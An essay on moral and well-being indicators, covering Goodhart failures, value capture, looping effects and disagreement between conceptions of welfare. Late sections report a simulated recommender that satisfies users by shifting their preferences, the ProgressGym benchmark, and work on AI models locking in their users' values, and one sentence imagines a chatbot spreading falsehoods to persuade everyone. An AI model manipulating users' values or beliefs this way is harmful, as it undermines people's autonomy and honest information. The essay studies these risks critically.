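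In well-being surveys, questions that ask people to evaluate their lives track material prosperity more closely, while questions about feelings track whether people were treated with respect, had friends to count on and learned something new. Some researchers prefer life evaluation because it responds more to income and good government. As Alexandrova and Haybron point out, this preference assumes that welfare depends strongly on those things. If welfare is pleasure, the weaker response of questions about feelings may be correct, and good government may matter mainly for other reasons, such as justice.

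Avoiding theory can also distort the questions. PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire, asks whether people feel attentive, alert or proud, but not whether they feel joy, sadness or anxiety. Its designers used a statistical procedure to choose the words from a long list of English mood words. Alexandrova and Haybron want validation studies to examine "normative validity" too, which is whether a scale gives weight to what makes the thing it measures important. They acknowledge that philosophers will disagree about this, but suggest that it should at least count against a scale if no theory of well-being treats what it measures as important.

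Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, ask whether construct validation can answer someone who doubts that any scale measures welfare. In their main example, a perfectionist theory holds that students live well when they develop their higher capacities, and its scale measures self-discovery. A rival theory holds that welfare is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant mental states. Suppose the rival's scale correlates better with life satisfaction, income and social life, and the rival theory also predicts these correlations better. Under construct validation, this is evidence that the students' welfare consists in pleasant states.

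Whether anyone should accept that evidence depends on what they think can support a theory of welfare. Methodological naturalists, as Lange and Grünbaum call them, allow survey results to overturn a theory of what welfare is. Non-naturalists judge such theories by conceptual argument and imagined cases, so on their view no correlation can refute the perfectionist. Validation therefore reassures only sceptics who accept that data could show their own theory of welfare is wrong.

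Even a naturalist seems to need some prior view of welfare here. The pleasure scale was preferred because its scores correlated with income and social life, but a perfectionist can deny that a measure of welfare should correlate with these. The comparison with thermometers is also weaker than it looks, because people who disagreed about heat seldom had a moral stake in one reading over another.

Some disputes about moral indicators, like disputes about thermometers, are about whether the measurements are accurate. In 2023 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng suggested that indices based on expert judgment may exaggerate the worldwide decline of democracy. *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* describes this debate. Whether experts have become gloomier is a factual question, and researchers can look for evidence by comparing the experts' scores with more objective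 records. But a country with fair elections and a timid press may or may not count as democratic, depending partly on what democracy means.

### Who decides what to count

If data cannot determine which conception of well-being to use, Alexandrova and Fabian think researchers have three options. They can treat "well-being" as a technical term with no evaluative content, meaning whatever the scale measures. They can defend a value judgment of their own, or they can obtain one through a legitimate political process. A technical definition is harmless in a laboratory, but a ministry that adopted one would still have to explain why people should want more of what it had defined. Alexandrova and Fabian favour the political process, at least where the results affect policy, and they tried it with the British anti-poverty charity Turn2us to develop a conception of thriving.

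Defenders of life satisfaction often say their measure is already democratic, because each respondent applies their own standard. Alexandrova and Fabian reply that nobody asked the respondents whether life satisfaction fairly represents their view of well-being. Someone can be satisfied with a life they would not call good for them, perhaps because they have stopped hoping for more. *Between Thickness and Comparability* (2026) makes a related criticism of the *World Happiness Report*, which ranks countries by a single ladder question like Gallup's. The question leaves open which aspects of life the respondents considered. Because it doesn't commit anyone to a conception of well-being, it makes countries easy to compare, but it is hard to say what a higher-scoring country has more of.

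Choosing the conception leaves other value choices open. Thoma (2024), in *Social Science, Policy and Democracy*, separates disagreements about what to count from disagreements about how to compare different kinds of benefit, how much weight each person should get, and how important the result is relative to other aims. Her main example is inflation. The British consumer price index weights households in proportion to their spending. Suppose a rich household spends £9,000 a month and its prices rise by 2 percent, while a poor one spends £1,000 and its prices rise by 12 percent. Inflation is 3 percent if households are weighted by spending and 7 percent if they count equally. Neither figure contains a measurement error, but a campaigner against poverty and a central banker could each call the other's figure misleading.

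Thoma argues that even a democratically chosen indicator can leave some people without the information they need to argue for what they value. She gives the example of a family choosing a holiday from an information pack. The brothers care about ice cream and one child cares about water, but the pack covers ice cream in great detail and leaves out the beaches. Even if the family had voted fairly for that emphasis, the child who loves water could not make a case for any destination. Similarly, if a country publishes only mean life satisfaction, people who think welfare is something else have no figures to support their criticism of the government. Thoma therefore recommends publishing several indicators side by side, or letting users change the weights in an index.

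This would also give some protection against extremal failure, since people would notice if a ministry raised satisfaction by sacrificing autonomy. But officials still have to combine the indicators when they choose a policy, as Thoma accepts. Having several indicators also gives them more to choose from when they report success. If ten indicators each had an even chance of rising or falling, independently of the others, at least one would rise 99.9 percent of the time.

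### A proxy that rival theories could share

An indicator might avoid these disputes if people with different theories could all accept it as a sign of what they value. Jeremy Evans, whose idea of a "proxy property" Albersmeier mentions, makes the fullest case for this in *A Working Definition of Moral Progress* (2016). Evans proposes as the proxy a lasting rise in a population's average welfare, ideally measured by several subjective and objective indicators together. It would work much as brain states do in medicine. Philosophers disagree about whether pain simply is a brain state, but they all trust anaesthetics because they agree that certain brain states reliably accompany pain.

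The argument has four premises.

- People who disagree about what moral progress is can still use the same indicator if it reliably goes together with progress on each of their views.
- Happier people tend to behave better. Evans cites research in which they are more generous, trusting and helpful, and in which happier countries have less corruption, fewer human rights violations and less hostility to immigrants.
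- Long-term changes in a population's welfare depend heavily on its institutions, so when welfare rises, the usual reason is that institutions have become better at meeting people's needs and supporting their autonomy and relationships.
- Each of the main moral traditions values something on this list.

For utilitarians, greater happiness is moral progress. Followers of Aristotle think that living well includes acting virtuously, and happier people seem more inclined to do so. Those who base morality on a list of duties should welcome that happier people help others more often. Kantians are harder to persuade, because Kant denied that producing happiness gives an action its moral worth. Evans replies that Kant also judged institutions, as in his proposal to abolish standing armies, and that institutions that respect people are more common in happy countries. Evans does not expect to convince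 some egoists, some libertarians, or people who want humanity to die out.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about behaviour. Evans makes the causal claim that making people happier is very likely to make them more ethical, but much of the evidence only compares people or countries as they are. If respect for rights makes populations happy, a Kantian can use happiness to identify countries that respect rights, but a government that raises happiness some other way may do nothing for rights. Evans also cites some experiments in which people behaved better after their happiness was raised, and he allows that happiness and ethical behaviour may each increase the other. These experiments partly support the causal claim, but they are weak evidence about the effects of large, lasting changes to a whole society.

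The strength of the correlation also depends on what one compares. Evans notes that equality between races and sexes has improved in the United States over several decades, while happiness has stayed about the same by some measures. A disease that killed the frail would raise average welfare without any moral improvement. He expects such cases to matter less in comparisons across many populations. His argument therefore supports using the indicator to learn which institutions are associated with better societies more strongly than it supports judging one government by a single year's change.

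Evans also thinks the average is unlikely to rise because only the most advantaged gained, and the arithmetic supports him. If the happiest 1 percent of people move from 8 to 10, the average rises by 0.02, but if the least happy 10 percent move from 3 to 6, it rises by 0.3. Exploitation of a small minority is more worrying. If 5 percent of people fall from 7 to 2 and everyone else gains 0.3 points, the average still rises by 0.035. Evans answers that happier populations tend to have fewer exploitative institutions. But his evidence comes from existing countries, and a government that searched specifically for ways to raise the average might find an exception.

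Evans's reply to the case of a happiness drug has a similar weakness. He doubts that such a drug will soon exist and thinks it would barely affect objective measures such as access to education. He adds that people who took it would probably be kinder and more trusting, as happy people are now. But happy people today mostly have good relationships and decent institutions, and nobody knows whether their kindness comes from these or from the happiness itself. Evans also says that if the correlation failed in this case, people could simply mark it as an exception. But to recognise the exception, they would need some standard other than the indicator.

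### Agreement in ordinary cases

All of Evans's evidence comes from existing societies, and rival moral theories may agree about these much more than they would about unusual ones. Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, notes that the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip, although arm strength and grip strength are correlated. The same is true of measures of happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they report positive emotions, and African countries when they say how meaningful their lives are.

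Alexander suggests that people learn the word "happy" from easy examples, such as a healthy millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These examples fit several conceptions of happiness equally well, so two people can learn slightly different concepts and agree in almost every case, yet disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier. Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict rules all favour giving to charity and oppose stealing from the poor. But if someone with unlimited power arranged the universe according to each theory, the results would be entirely different, and most people would find all of them horrible.

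This leaves much of Evans's proposal intact. A proxy that several theories share can be useful for comparing Denmark with a dictatorship, where the theories agree. It is much less useful for comparing extreme societies, which a powerful optimizer of any one conception would tend to produce.

Guzey, in *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, objects that Alexander assumes a positive correlation between the parts of happiness without showing it. A company founder under crushing pressure may find the work deeply meaningful and often miserable, and one can choose examples that suggest any correlation. The objection is fair for meaning and pleasant emotion. If their correlation were -0.2, the most meaningful of 100 lives would on average be half a standard deviation below average in pleasant emotion, so the two conceptions would conflict well before the extremes.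 Other parts of happiness are positively correlated. *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* reports correlations between 0.62 and 0.68 between that scale and two single-question measures of well-being in the 1985 study. The questions are fairly similar, and errors in the answers probably lower the correlations.

### How far apart do two conceptions drift?

A simple model shows how much harm such a disagreement can do. Suppose each available policy has a value on two conceptions of welfare, satisfaction and pleasure. Both values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the ministry can measure both without error. If the ministry picks two policies at random, the same one is better on both conceptions 86 percent of the time. If it picks the policy with the most satisfaction, that policy's expected pleasure is 0.9 times its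 satisfaction.

| Policies compared | Satisfaction of the most satisfying policy | Pleasure of that policy | Value on each conception if chosen by the average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 2.44 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 3.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 4.74 |

Someone who thinks welfare is pleasure would have preferred the most pleasant policy, which among 100 is worth 2.51 to them. When the ministry selects for satisfaction instead, they get 2.26, a loss of 0.25. When it searches a million policies, the loss grows to 0.49, but they are still much better off because the chosen policy gives them 4.38. As a compromise, the ministry could choose by the average of the two conceptions, which among a million policies loses only 0.12 in satisfaction and gains 0.36 in pleasure.

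The mathematics is the same as for regressional failure, with the difference between the conceptions replacing the survey error, but the remedy is different. Suppose the ministry measures satisfaction with the error used earlier, so that four fifths of a high score is real. The best of 100 policies by score then delivers 2.24 in satisfaction and 2.02 in pleasure. Perfect data would raise these figures to 2.51 and 2.26. The remaining loss of 0.25 comes from the difference between satisfaction and pleasure, so a larger sample cannot reduce it. The ministry could reduce it by measuring pleasure as well, but it would first have to decide that pleasure counts.

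At a correlation of 0.65, closer to the figures for real scales, the most satisfying of a million policies would still deliver 3.16 in pleasure. Disagreement about the goal therefore does little harm as long as the relation between the conceptions stays the same, but it does serious harm if that relation changes at high scores. Suppose pleasure rises by 0.9 for every point of satisfaction up to 3, and then falls by 2 for every further point, because the only way to raise satisfaction further is to train people to want very little. The most satisfying of 100 policies would usually be unaffected, but the most satisfying of a million would have a satisfaction of about 4.86 and a pleasure of about -1, which is worse than average.

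Alexander has doubts about his own statistical comparison for this reason. People with an extremely strong grip still have strong arms, but a religious believer would not rank a universe full of euphoric nervous tissue as the second-best outcome. Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and then go to opposite ends of the region. A correlation of 0.9 between theories in familiar cases, where they share a track, would not show how much they agree in extreme cases.

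### Three readings of the goal

What counts as an indicator failing depends on what the goal is taken to be. On a realist reading, there is one moral truth about welfare, which nobody fully knows, and satisfaction and pleasure are competing hypotheses about it. On a pluralist reading, several conceptions are legitimate and none is uniquely correct. On a constructivist reading, people's own judgments are the standard, either their current judgments or those they would reach under better conditions, as in Kitcher's ideal conversation. Sauer argues in *Moral Teleology* that realism cannot account for moral progress, while Huemer's argument from the spread of liberal values depends on realism. The four failures are equally well defined only on the realist reading.

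| Failure | Realist | Pluralist | Constructivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Well defined, but nobody can check its size against the truth. | Well defined for each conception, with a different size for each. | Well defined. A survey can measure it if current judgments set the standard. |
| Extremal | Well defined, but evidence is scarcest where it matters most. | Can be a failure on one conception and a success on another. | Undefined where people have no settled judgment and would not reach one. |
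| Causal | Well defined. | Well defined for each conception, and some interventions fail on all of them. | Well defined if the intervention leaves the standard alone. |
| Adversarial | Well defined. | Clear when agents falsify records, unclear when they choose a convenient conception. | Unclear when agents influence the judgments that set the standard. |

A realist can treat the disagreement as ordinary uncertainty. Someone who is 60 percent confident that welfare is satisfaction should expect 4.67 standard deviations of welfare from the most satisfying of a million policies and 4.74 from the compromise, so they should choose the compromise even though they favour one side. This assumes that a standard deviation of pleasure, if welfare is pleasure, is worth as much as a standard deviation of satisfaction, if welfare is satisfaction. Choosing how to equate the two is itself a value judgment,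 of the kind Thoma calls commensuration.

A pluralist often has to specify a conception of the moral concept before saying that an indicator failed. For example, whether Norway's quota for company boards failed depended on whether equality includes a share of power. But a pluralist can call some cases failures without choosing a conception. Moving the political questions in a survey does not improve people's lives on any serious account of welfare, and counting children who never received a vaccine as vaccinated does not improve health.

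The same approach works for some extreme outcomes. A country where everyone is satisfied but nobody has any control over their life might be worse than the present on nearly every conception of welfare that people hold, which is all Neth's Actual Balance requires. But the two sides would disagree about a country where people are extremely satisfied but seldom feel strong pleasure. One would think the country had successfully pursued welfare, while the other would think the indicator no longer tracked it.

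Pluralism makes adversarial failure harder to prove. A government whose life satisfaction score has fallen could start reporting daily enjoyment instead, and sincerely defend this as a better measure of welfare. The World Bank staff who adjusted China's score also looked for items that were open to reasonable question. In *A model of faulty and faultless disagreement for post hoc assessments*, Heesen, Rubin and colleagues (2024) mathematically model disputes about how governments use evidence. They find that when the people affected disagree, outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone is at fault, and they recommend that decision-makers disclose their reasoning. A government that had named its conception of welfare before seeing the results would be easier to trust.

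If, on a constructivist reading, people's current judgments set the standard for what is right, an accurate poll of the consensus differs from that standard only by sampling error. A chatbot that persuaded everyone with the same argument full of falsehoods would then change the standard along with the poll, so there would be no failure to report. Most constructivists would want to avoid this result. They can do so by appealing to what people would judge after Kitcher's ideal conversation, but then the standard again can't be observed directly, and a poll can miss it.

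People may have no settled view about a country of minds that can copy themselves, and even an ideal conversation might not produce one. If it didn't, there would be no fact about how far such a country meets the goal, so nobody could say whether a high score there was a success or an extremal failure. The regulator would have to treat the indicator as applying only to cases that people's judgments cover.

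Moral realists seem to have as much practical reason as anyone else for caution when a search leads far from familiar cases. Alexander says the divergence of moral theories is a problem only for subjectivists, who think morality depends on people's own conception of it, because others can simply do what is actually right. But even if there is a correct answer in the extreme cases, as realists believe, it is hard to identify, because people support moral theories partly by their judgments about ordinary cases, and several theories fit those almost equally well.

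### Health and intelligence

One can object that none of these problems is specific to moral indicators. Alexandrova (2018), in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, observes that health also depends on a normative standard, and Anderson used intelligence as the example in developing her account of thick concepts. Doctors have still made people healthier without first agreeing on a definition of health. Weightlifters likewise hold competitions even though the components of physical strength diverge at the extremes.

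The objection is right that contested concepts are common and that an indicator isn't useless just because its concept is contested. Alexandrova herself argues that scientists should keep making claims about contested concepts and should develop principles for doing so. Medicine has been able to rely on disputed concepts mostly because people agree on its successes. A child who does not die of diphtheria is healthier on every conception of health. But when doctors have to compare a longer life with a less painful one, or decide whether deafness is an illness, the answer depends on the conception of health they use, and measures of health become controversial too.

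Weightlifting competitions stipulate that the strongest competitor is the one with the highest total from two lifts, and the only consequence for a competitor with a better grip is losing a contest. If a government stipulated that welfare is satisfaction, it would be choosing whose interests count when it spends public money. It could still usefully rank its options under each conception of welfare that its citizens seriously hold. If the same policies rank near the top each time, the dispute hardly affects the decision. But if a policy ranks first under one conception and near the bottom under another, the government cannot settle whether to adopt it by making its survey more accurate.

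## When the indicator changes the concept it measures

A government's statistics may change its citizens' conceptions of welfare. If a country publishes average life satisfaction every month for 30 years, and newspapers and schools discuss welfare in those terms, people may come to think that living well just means being satisfied. A government that ranks its options under each conception of welfare its citizens hold assumes that its statistics don't have this effect. The four Goodhart failures cannot describe such a change, because each compares the indicator M with a goal G that stays the same. Neth's proofs about proxies also assume that optimization changes the state of the world but not the true value of each state.

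### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls one way the goal can move "value capture" (*Value Capture*, 2024). A person or group begins with values that are subtle or still forming. They encounter an explicit, usually simplified version of those values in their surroundings and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own situation. Nguyen's opening example is a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

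The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied a larger example in American law schools. Law schools once had different missions, such as academic research or serving poor communities nearby, and applicants had to think about which they wanted. After the magazine *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, any school that kept an unusual mission fell in the ranking and soon lost donations and applicants. Administrators who chased the ranking may simply have been responding to incentives, but according to Nguyen, most applicants seemed to care about the ranking for its own sake and took the "best" school to be the one at the top.

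The case closest to a moral indicator is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, the committee behind the index published a long report with the ranking, in which it warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to improve their positions, although a higher position brought no concrete reward.

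Capture can be hard to notice, because people may keep describing their values as before. Nguyen calls this application capture and gives the example of an academic who still says that truth and understanding matter most, but judges every article by its citation count. A ministry could likewise keep autonomy in its official definition of welfare while judging every programme by its satisfaction score. To detect this, one would have to check whether officials ever overrule the score, because asking them what welfare means would not reveal it.

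People can use a number as a rough guide without being captured by it. Someone may count steps for a few months, ask whether their body feels any better, and drop the step counter if it doesn't. Nguyen objects to giving up that kind of control because values serve people better when adjusted in light of experience. After taking up rock climbing, Nguyen was miserable trying to advance up the standard difficulty scale, but flourished after deciding to aim for elegant movement instead. Large institutions cannot allow such adjustments because they need measures that mean the same everywhere. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only local people could say how big it was. A distant office can administer land in acres, but acreage doesn't measure how many people the land will feed.

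Letting people choose their own measure solves only part of this problem. Nguyen describes, in slightly fictionalized form, a campaign by humanities departments against budget cuts. They agreed to demand 5 percent more posts and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen also wanted creative work and a diversity of intellectual interests, but nobody could track those over the years, so they did not become targets. Nguyen calls this value swamping. The same could happen to a democratically chosen conception of well-being, such as the one Alexandrova and Fabian favour, if it had to work for a whole country.

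### Can it be good to have the wrong values?

Nguyen does not claim that value capture is always bad. A shared, rigid target may be worth its drawbacks for vaccination or carbon emissions, but probably not for fitness or music. The Publishers Weekly review of Nguyen's 2026 book, *The Score*, reports a similar division, with simple metrics for large institutions and more flexible values for hobbies and art. Welfare is hard to place in this division, because governments need to compare it across millions of people who live well in different ways.

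Ridge (2021), in *The Value of Value Capture*, goes further and argues that capture can help people because the new values are inaccurate. Suppose someone would ideally drink in moderation but has a high risk of alcoholism. If each drink has a 1 in 2,000 chance of starting an addiction, any single drink may be worth the risk, but 1,000 drinks have a 39 percent chance of starting one. This person would do better to believe, falsely, that even one drink is a disaster. An app that counts sober time to the minute and awards a chip for each milestone can help maintain that belief. Ridge concludes that values can be inaccurate without making a life go worse.

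The same argument applies to some moral indicators. A police force that treats any beating of a prisoner as an absolute failure may behave better than one with a subtler view of when force is justified, because officers with the subtler view could find an excuse each time. But Ridge's argument relies on how well the captured person's life actually goes, which is a standard that person no longer uses. If a whole society has adopted the simpler value, it may have nobody left who can apply the richer one. Neth also has doubts about Nguyen's conclusion, and points out that people need some proxy when their true values are too complicated to measure. That need is a good reason to use a number, but it doesn't justify forgetting what the number stands for.

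### People who change when someone counts them

In *Kinds of People*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (2006) describes a related process. He argues that scientists and officials treat groups such as the poor or the obese as definite classes with fixed properties, but that studying and managing these people changes them, so they are no longer quite the same kind of people. He calls this the looping effect and the people "moving targets". Researchers complete the loop when they revise the classification to fit the changed people.

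Gallup's class of "thriving" people could produce a loop of this kind. Employers might start sending staff who fall outside it on courses that teach them to think of their lives as a ladder and set goals for the next rung. After some years, these people would differ from those Gallup first studied, and a rating of 7 would no longer be associated with the same health or friendships. Gallup might then move the cut-off, which would change who is sent on the courses. This could all happen without anyone's values changing, whereas value capture always involves a change in values.

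### Changed answers, changed wants and changed words

When an indicator has been in use for a long time, its score may rise even if people's lives have not become better in the sense they first understood. People may use the response scale differently, they may want different things, or an institution may have redefined "a better life" to mean a higher score.

Since the 1990s, medical researchers have studied changes in how patients rate themselves, which they call response shift. Patients can change their standard for a good or bad rating (recalibration), the importance they give to different parts of life, or their idea of what quality of life is. Researchers usually detect recalibration by asking patients after treatment to rate how they were before it, then comparing the answer with the rating they gave at the time. Suppose a patient rated her life 5 before treatment and 6 afterwards,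 but now says it was really a 3 before. Her original ratings show a gain of 1 point, but on her present scale the gain is 3 points.

In 2006 Carolyn Schwartz and colleagues pooled the longitudinal studies that had measured such shifts. The effects were mostly small, around 0.3 standard deviations for fatigue and overall quality of life and 0.1 for pain, and their direction varied. On a life satisfaction survey with a standard deviation of 2, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations would be 0.6 points, the same size as the effect of Gallup's political questions. But these patients' health was changing, and publishing a national average would presumably cause a much smaller shift. The method also relies on memory, and a patient who expects treatment to help may remember her earlier life as worse than it was.

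Recalibration does not change the goal, so a ministry can in principle correct for it. Changes in what people want are harder to deal with. If people come to care less about autonomy, their satisfaction may rise even after they lose some autonomy, and they are using the scale correctly when they report the increase. Whether their welfare has risen depends on whether welfare consists in getting what one wants now.

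A concept can be redefined without anyone changing how they think about it. For example, Parliament could pass a law saying that "welfare", for the purposes of public spending, means the average score in the official survey. M would then equal G by definition. An auditor who followed the law could never report a Goodhart failure, because the discrepancy would always be zero.

### A recommender that changes its user

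Software that recommends videos or articles can alter what its users want, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a small simulation of this. Each item of content is a number, and the user originally prefers items close to 0.2. The algorithm begins at 0 and asks after each item whether the user would have liked a higher or lower number. It then moves in that direction, by steps that shrink over time. The user gradually gets used to whatever the algorithm shows, so that the preference at round t is

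(α × 0.2 + the sum of all items so far) / (α + t).

A small α means the user is easily influenced. For the real user α is 5, but the developers who test the algorithm believe it is 50. After 100 items, the real user's original preference makes up only 5 percent of what they want, while the developers think it still makes up a third.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried 100,000 versions of the algorithm with different step sizes. Measured and real satisfaction over 100 rounds had a correlation of 0.8. The version that did best in the developers' test scored 61,099 there but only 986 with the real user. Another version would have scored 56,539 with that user. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the example is suggestive but does not show that Goodhart's law applies in practice.

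The simulation ignores the possibility that the change in preference is itself the harm. Its formula measures satisfaction, both in the test and in reality, by how close each item is to what the user wants at that moment. If 100 items average 0.1, the real user's preference falls to about 0.105. An item at 0.105 then earns the maximum of 100,000 points for that round, whereas it would earn about 110 if measured against the original preference of 0.2. A developer who estimated α correctly would remove the failure that El-Mhamdi and Hoang found, but the algorithm could still satisfy people mainly by changing what they want.

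### Testing AI against nine centuries of change

An AI system that learns its values from people and then influences those people could slow or stop moral change. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for studying this risk. It represents the people of each century from the 13th to the 21st with language models trained on texts from that century, and summarizes each model's values in 19 dimensions using 5,104 questions. In one task, an AI system has to keep up with the changing values, and in another it has to anticipate them.

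The third task includes feedback. In each simulated century, the AI system learns from the preferences of the model that represents people. The researchers then train that model on the AI system's answers while also moving it towards the next century. The score depends on how closely the simulated people's values resemble those of the real later centuries, with more weight on the latest ones. With one training method, an AI system that merely followed current values scored 36.7, one that used a simple forecast scored 36.5, and one that used a more elaborate forecast scored 39.0. With another method, following scored 38.6, and both kinds of forecast damaged the AI system too badly for the researchers to test it. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They also admit that their models can reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent, and nearly all the texts are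 in English.

The benchmark is itself a moral indicator, and an obviously imperfect one, because it treats whatever people later came to believe as progress. The researchers describe this as a way to stay neutral about values. If people today are wrong about factory farming, an AI system that helped its simulated users see this early would probably lose points. The benchmark can measure whether an AI system keeps people from changing as they actually did, but not whether the change was good.

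Later work has looked for the same feedback in real use. Using records of conversations with GPT models, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) reports sudden, lasting falls in the diversity of what people discussed after new versions came out. These falls are consistent with a loop in which people and models reinforce each other's views, but they could also have happened because the new versions attracted different users.

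Philosophers disagree about whether such influence is a problem in itself. *Inauthentic Value Shifts* argues that AI can alienate people from their identity, and that this is a particular concern for cultures outside the rich West, because language models tend to have Western values. It reports a reply by Aboodi (2025), who holds that such shifts may be a problem if they result from manipulation, but not in themselves. Aboodi also holds that the worry about authenticity is peculiarly Western.

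### One town, judged twice

Suppose people in a town once thought of welfare as satisfaction and autonomy in equal parts. After 20 years of published satisfaction scores, they think of it as satisfaction alone. During that time the council could have reduced unemployment, but instead it ran a programme that made life easier and more pleasant by making many decisions for people.

| | Satisfaction | Autonomy | Welfare on the earlier concept | Welfare on the later concept |
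|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6.5 | 7.0 | 6.75 | 6.5 |
| After the programme | 7.5 | 5.0 | 6.25 | 7.5 |
| If the council had reduced unemployment | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The programme lowered welfare by 0.5 on the earlier concept and raised it by 1 on the later one. Someone who requires an improvement on both concepts would reject the programme and choose the employment policy, which raises welfare by 0.25 on the earlier concept and by 0.5 on the later one.

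People are likely instead to compare how good they remember life seeming at the time, which was 6.75 by the concept they then held, with 7.5 by the concept they hold now. This suggests a gain of 0.75, which neither concept supports. One can split this gain into a loss of 0.5 from the change in the town and a gain of 1.25 from the change in the concept, or equally well into a gain of 1 from the town and a loss of 0.25 from the concept. Economists have the same problem when they compare prices between years in which people buy different things. The ministry should at least use one concept for both years, and preferably publish the result for each concept.

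### Does the taxonomy need a fifth type?

An anonymous essay, *Is “Value Capture” a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, reports that Nguyen regards value capture as more insidious than Goodhart's law. In Goodhart's law a simplified objective rewards the wrong behaviour, whereas in value capture people adopt the objective as their own. One could still try to classify this change as a causal Goodhart failure, since using an indicator affects people.

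The causal category covers part of the problem. If publishing the average leads people to recalibrate their answers, the score changes without any change in welfare, which is an ordinary causal failure. Changes in what people want also fit, as long as the standard stays fixed. Suppose the goal, G, was always for people to get what they want. Their wants are then part of the state of the world, and a policy that changes them may raise G, lower it or leave it unchanged, like any other policy.

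Causal Goodhart failure does not describe cases where the standard itself changes. It requires the regulator to intervene, but a foundation that only selects towns can also lose its original goal. Its staff might read satisfaction tables for 20 years without influencing a single town, yet come to think that welfare is satisfaction and stop noticing that the towns they choose have little autonomy. The relation between satisfaction and autonomy would not have changed in any town, but the staff would be applying a different goal (G).

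It seems best to keep the taxonomy at four and treat capture as a separate problem. In all four failures the indicator diverges from the goal, whereas capture usually brings the two closer together by changing the goal. Adding capture as a fifth type would also wrongly imply that it is always a failure. But anyone who reports that an indicator has or has not failed should say whose concept of the goal they used, and from what date. In the town that lost its autonomy, an audit that used only the current concept could find that the indicator matched the goal perfectly.

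### When a new concept is an improvement

The strongest reason not to treat every such change as a loss is that earlier concepts were often worse. Until 1991, English law treated marriage as a wife's standing consent to sex with her husband. People once called far less of their treatment of animals and children "cruelty" than they do now. A rule that accepted only changes that were also improvements by the standard of the old concept would have protected some serious moral mistakes.

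Improving a concept can also make an indicator look worse. Suppose people in a country treat animals cruelly 1,000 times a year by today's standards, but the law recognises only 600 of these acts as cruelty. Over a decade, cruel acts of every kind fall by 10 percent and the law expands to cover them all. The official count rises from 600 to 900. Under the earlier concept, the count would fall from 600 to 540, and under the later one, from 1,000 to 900, so both show an improvement that the published series hides. Counting both years by the same concept therefore helps whether the concept changed for better or worse, but it does not show which.

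One proposed test is whether people would keep the new concept if they knew how they came to hold it. If the townspeople learned that officials had chosen satisfaction because it was cheap to measure, some of them might want autonomy back. The test works well for exposing manipulation, such as a chatbot spreading false claims. It works less well for detecting the kind of capture that worries Nguyen, who stresses that people often agree to it. People who buy Fitbits know that the step count will motivate them, and want it to. The test can also reject good changes, because people may have adopted a better concept for bad reasons. A king who freed slaves to weaken a rival might have left his subjects with a sounder idea of freedom.

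Another approach is to ask whether the new concept serves people's values better. In *Value Magnetism*, Richardson (2024) criticizes the view that our goals and interests determine which concepts we should use, and argues that factors partly independent of our values settle some disputes about this. This matters when values have been captured, because people who care only about satisfaction will find that a concept of welfare without autonomy serves them very well. Richardson's view avoids this circularity, but it requires objective values, and a ministry that cannot observe welfare has no better access to those.

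It may be more useful to look at the reasons for the change. Those who extended "cruelty" to farm animals could argue that the old concept already condemned causing needless suffering, and that animals suffer. The townspeople had no comparable reason to drop autonomy, which was just missing from the tables. It is suspicious when a concept loses exactly the parts that are hard to measure, although some of those parts may deserve to go. The test cannot simply favour broader concepts, because narrowing a concept can also be progress, as when sacred objects lost their moral standing.

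A stricter version would give the same facts to a group that still holds the earlier concept and a group that holds the later one, and ask both to discuss the question. If both ended up with the later concept, that would be some evidence that it is better. If each group kept its own, familiarity would be a likely explanation for the town's change of mind. A ministry would have to run this test while some people still held the earlier concept.
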